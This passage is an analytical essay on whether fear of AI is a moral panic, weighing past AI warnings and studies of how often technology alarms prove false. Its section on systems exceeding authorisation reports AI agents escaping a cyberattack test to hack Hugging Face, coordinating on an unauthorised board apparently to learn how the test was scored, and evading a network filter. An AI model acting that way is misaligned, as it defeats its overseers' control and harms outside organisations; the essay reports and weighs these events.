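Stuart Hall and colleagues argued in *Policing the Crisis* (1978) that Britain's alarm over street robbery in the early 1970s was a moral panic because it far exceeded the threat. The British sociologist P. A. J. Waddington replied in a 1986 article that they had no standard for a proportionate reaction. Crime figures can show whether robbery is rising, but not how worried people should be about it. He concluded that "moral panic" was more a polemical term than an analytical one.

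Concern about AI is also hard to judge because the worst harm people fear lies in the future. Suppose the chance that AI will kill everyone is 1 in 1,000. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss (the probability times the number of deaths) is 8 million lives. If the chance is 5 percent, it is 400 million. Someone who reasons this way could think the public is too calm even at the lower figure. Someone who thinks the chance is practically zero, or that governments shouldn't plan around such guesses, could see hysteria in the same poll, which measures how many people are afraid but not whether their fear is justified.

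Narrower claims are easier to check. Luccioni and LaCroix write that research on AI companions, chatbots that people use for company, suggests early fears of social isolation were often exaggerated. They also note that inaccurate figures about AI's environmental impact keep circulating because companies disclose so little. An engineer with access to a data centre could measure its water use and compare it with protesters' claims. Critics of the alarm can therefore show that some concerns are out of proportion, but this doesn't show that concern about extinction is out of proportion too.

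### The argument that companies promote the panic

Luccioni and LaCroix believe that worry about AI is a moral panic that inverts the classic pattern. In Cohen's model, editors, bishops and politicians condemn a group with little power. With AI, they argue, the main promoters of catastrophe warnings are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies building it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

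They suggest several ways in which these companies benefit:

- A product that could destroy civilisation must be extremely powerful, so the warning also works as advertising.
- Fear that China will build such systems first helps companies to ask for investment, subsidised energy and weaker environmental rules.
- Large companies can afford licences and expensive safety procedures that might keep smaller rivals out of the market.
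- Talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms such as pollution, surveillance and the use of artists' work without permission.
- Companies can blame "rogue" AI for their own failures. Luccioni and LaCroix give the example of OpenAI's agents, which hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They think people should have treated this as an ordinary failure of corporate security.

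In their view, the vagueness of the term "AI" makes this easier. It covers small programs that help monitor wildlife, chatbots, and superintelligent systems that don't exist. A company can therefore use fears or hopes about one of these to justify spending on another.

Others had made parts of this argument before. In *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis*, Connolly (2024) suggested that technology executives' warnings might be "AI crisis theatre", in which they predict disaster while continuing to sell the product. But he also suggested that they may mean what they say, because many had become interested in longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority.

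Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, makes a similar charge against campaigners in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up by insisting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, was only a few years away. He says this gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that their models were vital to the nation. He also fears that people will ignore the warnings when real AGI arrives.

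### The evidence against this view

An alarm can be true even if a company benefits from it. Leaded petrol companies profited by reassuring the public, so it would be strange to treat both reassurance and warning as proof of bad faith without further evidence. A better approach is to test what the argument predicts. If the alarm were mainly a corporate product, few independent experts would share it, companies would welcome the rules it inspires, and they would seldom give up money because of it.

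Many of the people raising the alarm have no AI system to sell. In their introduction, Luccioni and LaCroix themselves cite warnings from some of the field's "most revered researchers" and open letters signed by thousands of people. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection for staff who warn the public about risks. Academics and former employees can also gain attention or funding from a warning, but that is a much weaker incentive than a stake in an AI company.

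The record on regulation is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill exempted small developers, so it would have burdened the largest companies but not most of their potential rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments, and the governor vetoed it.

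Defenders of the inverted-panic argument could reply that companies like vague warnings about the future but dislike rules that bind them now. That reply fits an event in September 2026, when Trump met several technology leaders at the White House and announced that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH.

A company gives up more by holding back a product than by issuing a warning. Anthropic says it had an early version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but delayed its release, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the market. The account of Anthropic's motives is its own, but it did lose the lead. The calls for a slowdown that company leaders made in 2026 are harder to interpret, because a slowdown would reduce their companies' growth but might also protect those already in front.

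Public opinion also weakens the argument. Two-thirds of Americans now oppose building more data centres, so if companies spread fear to win support for them, it has not worked on the public. It could still have worked on investors and officials, who matter more to the companies than the average voter. But Luccioni and LaCroix also claim that fear of extinction crowds out concern about present harms, and there is little sign of that in the October poll. Far more people worried about hacking and jobs than about extinction. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of both extinction (40 to 24 percent) and greater inequality (66 to 36 percent).

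The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran an experiment on how news headlines about AI affected 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. They reported in 2025 that headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

### What AI researchers expect

Researchers' views are the nearest thing to an independent estimate of the danger. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents gave probabilities for the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent. Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least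 a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet about 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

These figures are rough. Only about 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and skill at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 percent. Other respondents, asked only about cases in which this happened because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10 percent, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The survey is also three years old. It does show that serious worry was common among researchers and not confined to company leaders, but it does not measure the true risk.

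Prominent sceptics reject these estimates for different reasons. Yann LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, and thinks engineers will be able to build later systems with safe objectives. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, and think people can keep control through familiar measures such as audits and monitoring. They warn that drastic restrictions intended to prevent catastrophe could concentrate power in a few companies and make society less resilient.

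Marcus based his doubts about short timelines on failures he listed in the summer of 2025, including false statements, poor planning and illegal chess moves. That list described the systems of the time, so it can't establish how capable later ones will become. He still thinks the danger is real. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and says that even 10 to 20 years would not be a long time to prepare.

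## Warnings about AI that events have already tested

A few warnings about AI are now old enough to compare with what happened. The table gives a verdict on five of them as of October 2026. "Refuted" means the harm did not appear at the time or on the scale predicted. "Premature" means the systems people were worried about did not cause the harm, but later ones still plausibly could.

| Warning | When people gave it | Verdict |
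|---|---|---|
| Criminals and propagandists would misuse GPT-2 | 2019 | Premature |
| Deepfakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections | 2023–24 | Refuted, perhaps partly averted |
| Chatbots would help novices make biological weapons | 2023 | Unsupported for the models of mid-2025, open for later ones |
| Chatbots would harm vulnerable users | 1976 and 2023 | Probably borne out for some users, scale unknown |
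| AI systems would act outside their authorisation | 1960 and 2008 | Borne out |

None of the five is a clear case of averted harm, though countermeasures may have helped with elections and biology.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent prose, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote it.

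The evidence was text written by the model, in samples that OpenAI chose by hand. OpenAI admitted that getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but the model sometimes described fires burning under water. The samples showed that a machine could produce passable text cheaply, but not how many people would misuse it.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". This was more tentative than the statement people often remember, that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. OpenAI expected other researchers to be able to copy the work and wanted to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

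OpenAI then released the model in stages. The first version had about 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. Versions with 345 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In August OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million version could still change its plans.

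By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People surveyed by Cornell University researchers rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's writing at 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version's at 6.72, so releasing the full model added little risk. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and produced synthetic propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The model could do some of what OpenAI had feared, but few people seemed to want to use it that way.

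Delaying GPT-2's release probably did not avert much harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers replicated the model in whole or in part during 2019. From November that year anyone could download the original, and widespread misuse did not follow, as it should have if only the delay had been preventing it.

The warning about GPT-2 itself was a false alarm. But OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as later models wrote more reliable text. In 2024 it reported that five covert influence operations had used its newer models, for example to write posts and articles, though none had gained much of an audience. That misuse was on a far smaller scale than the word "flood" suggests.

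### The predicted flood of election deepfakes

ChatGPT and new image generators revived fears of misinformation. Commentators in 2023 predicted a "misinformation nightmare" and a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In January 2024, with elections due in many countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk.

Simon, Altay and Mercier forecast the opposite before the elections, in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already free and plentiful, yet most people saw few of them, and a small group of committed partisans consumed most of them. In their view, better fakes would not change much, since Photoshop had made convincing ones possible for decades. People read far more reliable news than misinformation, so to tip the balance, AI would have to increase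 the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable news. They described the alarm as one of a long series of moral panics, but they based their forecast on this evidence rather than on the comparison. They also acknowledged that most of the evidence came from rich democracies.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who had made a similar forecast, checked the outcome in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed every case in *WIRED*'s database of AI use in the 2024 elections. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody had meant to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to speak to voters. For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making a similar fake without AI, using an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

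Crude fakes made without AI were also more common than AI-generated ones. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the American election, found seven times as many.

The best-known deepfake of 2024 was a phone call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. PolitiFact notes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the site that AI drove neither of the two biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, which were about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

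A database of 78 cases from around the world surely misses some. A similar German Marshall Fund list had 133, over a slightly longer period. But journalists would probably have noticed a deepfake that changed an election, because they were looking hard for one and it would have had to reach a great many voters.

The cost comparison is less convincing. A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars for one fake recording, but a thousand different recordings would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars with actors and about $1,000 at the magician's price. Kapoor and Narayanan argue more convincingly that AI lowers the cost of making fakes but not the cost of getting them to voters.

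*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the quiet year. Influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to use AI openly, or to promote their own side, because hidden fakes carried legal and reputational risks. If so, the forecast that AI would do little damage was right, but partly for a reason the forecasters had not emphasised. The fine and criminal charges in New Hampshire may have averted some harm by discouraging imitators. Countries with weaker courts could not count on the same protection.

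The prediction that deepfakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections was wrong. But researchers told PolitiFact that deepfakes had been effective at stirring up partisan hostility, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI makes it easier for politicians to dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

### Chatbots that argue with voters

Simon, Altay and Mercier doubted that AI would make propaganda much more effective, because persuasion is difficult and tailoring messages to individuals has small effects. Later experiments supported them on tailoring but found that conversations with chatbots, which unlike deepfakes can answer people's objections, are surprisingly persuasive.

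*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. The models argued for a position on a political issue, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Giving a model information about the person added less than half a point to its effect. But a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

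The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but more of those claims were inaccurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. A small, freely available model also became about as persuasive as a much larger one once the researchers selected its most convincing replies. Restricting the largest companies' products would therefore not keep persuasive AI away from a determined propagandist.

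Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how much each group changed people's agreement, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
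|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, written at human speed, it made about 12 and tied with the coached debaters. People could barely tell whether their partner's claims were true.

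Conversations with AI also increased donations to Save the Children. People could give any part of a £1 bonus, and talking with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, 5 to 10 months after their political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

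A campaign that reached people in the last week before a vote would not need its effect to last for months. But the participants were paid volunteers, and their political conversations typically took 14 minutes, whereas a voter contacted by a campaign can simply close the window. People who come to agree with a policy also may not vote accordingly. The experiments show that AI can change minds when people agree to listen, but nobody has measured its effect on a real election. They don't support the deepfake prediction, which concerned a different technique, but they do weaken the reassurance that AI adds little to persuasion.

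### Help for novices in biology

In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that, within two to three years, AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He extrapolated from the rate at which AI was improving and from tests Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts, which found that the systems of the time could supply some of the missing knowledge, though unreliably. Many later warnings relied on written exams in which models outscored biologists. But laboratory work also takes manual skill, and a written exam can't measure whether a chatbot helps a beginner acquire it.

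Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work in biology. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the leading language models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

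The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people did so with AI (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent), so two more successes would have given the AI group the higher rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

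The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result was likely even if AI helped considerably.

Other measures were a little more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the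 planned one.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those with AI thought less of its help as the weeks passed. They often received incorrect DNA sequences and knew too little to notice.

These results count against the idea that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a capable virologist. A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial removed by supplying a working laboratory and letting people do the steps separately. But the beginners had four hours of AI training, and 40 percent of them never gave a model a photograph of their work. Companies have since released much more capable models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

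The absence of a known attack also does not prove Amodei's prediction wrong. He was predicting what people would be able to do, and very few people want to carry out an attack. Safety filters on public chatbots may have stopped some who tried.

### Harm to vulnerable users

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was alarmed by how people responded to it. In 1976 he wrote that short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested a narrower risk in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis because a chatbot seems so much like a person while the user knows it is not one. He had no cases yet and based his prediction on what psychiatrists know about delusions.

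Sceptics paid less attention to deceptive relationships with chatbots than to deepfakes. Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned in a footnote that chatbots might form relationships with people to mislead them, and set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". Within two years, plaintiffs were suing over relationships with chatbots, though they usually complained about the product itself, not about a propagandist using it.

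In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT for months before his suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, some of them over delusions.

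The facts in these cases are not settled, but the cases differ from the reports about Goethe's *Werther* because a chatbot responds to what a distressed person has just written, while a novel is the same for every reader. The transcript also survives, so a court can see whether the chatbot discouraged the person's plan or went along with it. The court still can't observe what would have happened without those replies.

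In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind a lonely or obsessed user is likely to have. That October it estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that comes to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

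Among hundreds of millions of people, many will be in crisis in any week and some will tell a chatbot, so these figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. They do show how much depends on its answers. In OpenAI's own test on conversations about self-harm, an updated model responded as the company wanted 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. The test used deliberately hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower, but even a low rate would affect many people.

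Controlled studies have produced mixed results. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. In the same year Michael Heinz and colleagues tested a chatbot designed for therapy, with staff monitoring the conversations. People with depression or anxiety who used it improved more than those on a waiting list.

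Østergaard's group later searched the health records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. They found a few dozen whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. Some others had used chatbots for company or to understand their illness. The search probably missed cases because clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots, and the records can't prove that a chatbot caused the harm.

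Østergaard's prediction seems to have been right for some patients. He described who would be at risk, and how, before there were known cases, which few critics of novels or radio did. Nobody knows how common the harm is, or whether chatbots prevent more crises than they worsen.

### Systems that exceed their authorisation

Norbert Wiener, whose forecast of mass unemployment failed, made a more successful prediction in 1960. He warned that a machine might pursue the purpose people had given it in ways they had not intended, and act too fast for them to intervene. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why this might happen even with a harmless goal. A system built to win at chess will win more often if it has more computing power and nobody switches it off. He argued that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot "will try to break into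 other machines and make copies of itself".

Omohundro's argument was theoretical, since no working system existed to test it on. Yann LeCun and others objected that a wish to dominate is a product of evolution, and that machines would not have one unless somebody built it in. But the argument requires only that a machine have a goal and be able to see that breaking a rule would help achieve it, not that it wish to dominate.

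In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could perform cyberattacks. Some of them broke out of the test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

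The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until the 20th.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. In September OpenAI reported that an agent in training had evaded a network filter to consult an outside chatbot. The company then paused training and other work in which its most capable models use tools.

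Luccioni and LaCroix have a point when they call the Hugging Face attack an ordinary security failure, because people built the inadequate barriers and told the agents to practise hacking. Anthropic likewise said its tests had been misconfigured, and a model that believes it is in an exercise may attack a real target without knowing it. Hacking by a system that was asked to hack is also weaker evidence for Omohundro's argument than hacking by one that starts doing it while playing chess.

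But poor security only explains how the agents could get out, not why hundreds of them joined an attack nobody had ordered. If METR is right about their aim, they were breaking into a company's computers to do better on a test, which is close to what Omohundro described and didn't require any wish to dominate.

The warning that AI systems would act outside their authorisation has therefore come true, but the feared loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the systems, has not occurred. OpenAI contained its agents once it had identified them, and both companies could still suspend work on their models. The July attack also shows that the people in charge may be slow to notice such actions.

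### The search for failed predictions of catastrophe

Critics often accuse people who worry about AI of predicting disasters that never happen. Around the start of 2025, a writer who shares the worry looked for such predictions. Besides looking at fears about older technologies, the writer checked several published accusations and found that none cited a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. The writer also asked publicly for examples on Twitter and received none that met this standard.

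The search found some embarrassing cases. A 2023 report by The Future Society, a policy group, had set a threshold above which models might threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Developers had already released models above it, apparently without disaster. The campaign group StopAI also allegedly once claimed on its website that all models above the same threshold risked causing extinction. The writer could not confirm this but found it plausible.

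The method was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers mostly agreed with the writer. The standard was also strict, excluding proposals for regulation, exaggerated headlines and mistaken forecasts about jobs, such as Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, could not fail the test because he has declined to give dates. The writer admitted that it is hard to hold anyone to warnings without dates.

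Still, the distinction between a prediction and a precaution is sound. Suppose a campaigner thinks each new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and wants the government to restrict them all. A catastrophe would become more likely than not only after about 69 releases, so a few harmless ones are hardly evidence against the campaigner. They would be much stronger evidence against someone who put the chance at 50 percent, because three harmless releases in a row would then happen only one time in eight.

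Other critics reach a much harsher verdict because they count different things as failed forecasts. The essayist Casey Mock, whom Marcus quotes with approval, wrote in 2026 that the forecasts of the "doomer community" had been wrong "nearly without exception". His main complaint is that campaigners expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments, and did not foresee that a government told of AI's enormous power might try to seize it for military use. That may be a serious failure of judgement, but it does not show that predictions of an AI catastrophe were wrong.

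The outcomes of these five warnings do not test the claim that AI could cause human extinction. The quiet elections of 2024 are not evidence against it, because the argument does not involve deepfakes. The incidents of 2026 support one of its premises, that capable systems may pursue a goal in ways their developers did not authorise. The claim also requires systems that can defeat every attempt to stop them, and most people who make it expect those to come later. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to become more intelligent than people within 5 to 20 years, which means by 2043 at the latest. The writer who searched for failed predictions conceded that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the people who warned of it cried wolf.

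## How often alarms about technology prove false

A list of moral panics contains only false alarms, because people call an episode a moral panic only if they already think the fear was excessive. Such a list therefore can't show that most alarms about technology were overblown, yet supporters of the historical argument against alarm about AI usually defend that premise with examples such as novels, comic books and bicycles.

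A list of past panics can't show how often alarms prove false, because it includes only the false ones. Suppose people raised 100 alarms over the past century. If 60 were sound, the list would contain the other 40, and if 95 were sound, it would contain five. The failure rate on the list would be 100 percent in both cases. A list of neglected dangers, such as asbestos, tobacco and leaded petrol, has the opposite fault because it includes only alarms that proved sound.

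### What one example can prove

People once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe. This is a popular example in arguments that AI will be safe too, but it shows only that at least one alarm in history was false, which nobody doubts. Coffee isn't even a clear case, because Charles II of England was right that his opponents were meeting in the coffee houses when he tried to close them in 1675.

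People who worry about AI sometimes reason in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story is a good reason not to be certain that something is impossible. But it doesn't show how often experts make this mistake, so it gives us little reason to think superintelligent AI is more likely.

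The best defense of the coffee example is that nobody offers it as proof on its own. It reminds listeners of many similar cases, which together suggest that people tend to overestimate new dangers. This is a normal way to argue, since nobody has time to recite every case. But listeners also know of dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco and opioid painkillers. Using the pattern as evidence requires showing that false alarms outnumber sound ones in a sample of alarms chosen without regard to how they turned out.

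### Three attempts to count

People concerned about AI have asked for a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. They want it to record, for example, whether people working on the technology shared the fear and whether the claim would have survived scrutiny at the time. Nobody appears to have published such a dataset. Researchers have made smaller counts of alarms about health and the environment, but their results differ widely.

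In *The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished manuscript (Green 2011), Kesten Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong judged that all 26 alarms in their sample were false. They had searched the literature and asked experts for alarms similar to the one about climate change, and kept 26 of the 71 suggestions they received. Each of the 26 was a forecast that human effects on the environment would cause a catastrophe, and each had support from experts, politicians and the media, along with calls for strong action. Governments acted in 23 cases and, in their view, did harm in 20.

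The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general method but disputed the scores for the two cases he knew about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Gelman (2013) writes in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* that researchers believe radon causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong had scored the radon forecast as wrong about the direction of the effect, which would mean that radon saves lives. They gave the same score to the fear that power lines cause cancer, although most scientists thought power lines had no effect either way.

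If radon is dangerous, the number of accurate forecasts can't be zero. An error this basic in one of only two cases also casts doubt on the other 24. Green and Armstrong concluded from their count that the alarm about global warming also appeared false, but the planet has kept warming since.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reached almost the opposite conclusion in a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency. They looked for cases in which somebody had accused a government of regulating a danger that was minor or didn't exist, and found 88. They then compared each accusation with reviews by international bodies and national agencies, or with journal articles if there were no such reviews. A case counted as a regulatory false alarm only if it met two conditions:

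- Regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

Four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms: the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. The danger was real in about a third of the cases, and the evidence was still inconclusive in another third.

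Most of the remaining cases were alarms that no regulator had acted on. In a few, the people raising the alarm had considered only one of several risks, or regulators had faced a choice between risks. For example, nitrites in bacon can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. American regulators reduced the permitted amount of nitrites instead of banning them.

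Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected dangers, but their count can't support this. They started with 88 cases that somebody had already called false alarms and found that four met a strict standard. That measures how often such accusations held up, not how often alarms in general prove false. The neglected dangers in the agency's earlier volume are also a poor comparison, because its editors had selected them for being neglected.

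The requirement that regulators had acted also leaves out some obvious false alarms. In 1998 a small study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Large studies found no link, but in the meantime many British parents had refused the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner don't count this scare as a false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The same rule would exclude most fears about novels and radio thrillers, which seldom led to legislation.

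They were also generous in deciding which dangers were real, so a warning could count even if it greatly exaggerated the harm. They included acid rain because it had damaged some high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, although a 1996 US government assessment found that most forests were not known to be affected.

Some of the undecided cases may also turn out to be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner classed brain cancer from mobile phones as undecided, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link. Their work still weakens the claim that nearly all alarms are false, because they took their cases from other people's lists of supposed false alarms, and about a third of the dangers on those lists were real.

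The 1976 swine flu campaign in the United States shows that acting on a false alarm can be reasonable. That January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain was similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and every new strain scientists knew of until then had led to a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines and vaccinated 40 million people, but no epidemic came, and the campaign led to some deaths.

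The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, spending $135 million on it made financial sense as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 3.5 percent. This calculation ignores the vaccine's side effects, which were a good reason to consider one adviser's suggestion to store the doses until the danger became clearer.

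Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 health warnings from Edward Lawless's 1977 book on public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971, and judged them with almost 30 more years of evidence. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review from Resources for the Future, which published Mazur's book, reports that 18 were valid and 13 were not. The valid warnings included one about thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and the false ones included a scare over cranberries treated with weedkiller.

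| Count | Where the cases came from | Cases | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Armstrong | The literature and experts' suggestions | 26 | 26 |
| Mazur | A 1977 book on public controversies | 31 | 13 |
| Hansen and Tickner | Published accusations of needless regulation | 88 | 4 |

Mazur's finding that 42 percent of the warnings were false deserves the most weight, because he used a list Lawless had made decades earlier and so could not pick cases to suit a conclusion. Even if the 31 cases had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 26 to 59 percent. The sample was not random, because Lawless chose controversies that had attracted public attention. Experts also still disagree about some of the dangers. The warnings concerned health, so the figure is weak evidence about fears of new media or lost jobs.

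### Disasters that people prevented

Anyone who counts alarms also has to decide how to classify disasters that people prevented. If these count as false alarms, the apparent rate of false alarms rises every time a warning leads people to prevent a disaster.

Programmers had been repairing the dates in old software for years before the public took much notice of the millennium bug, or Y2K. An international centre backed by the United Nations tracked each country's progress and shared methods of repair. The United States and Russia cooperated so that neither would mistake a computer fault in its warning system for a missile attack.

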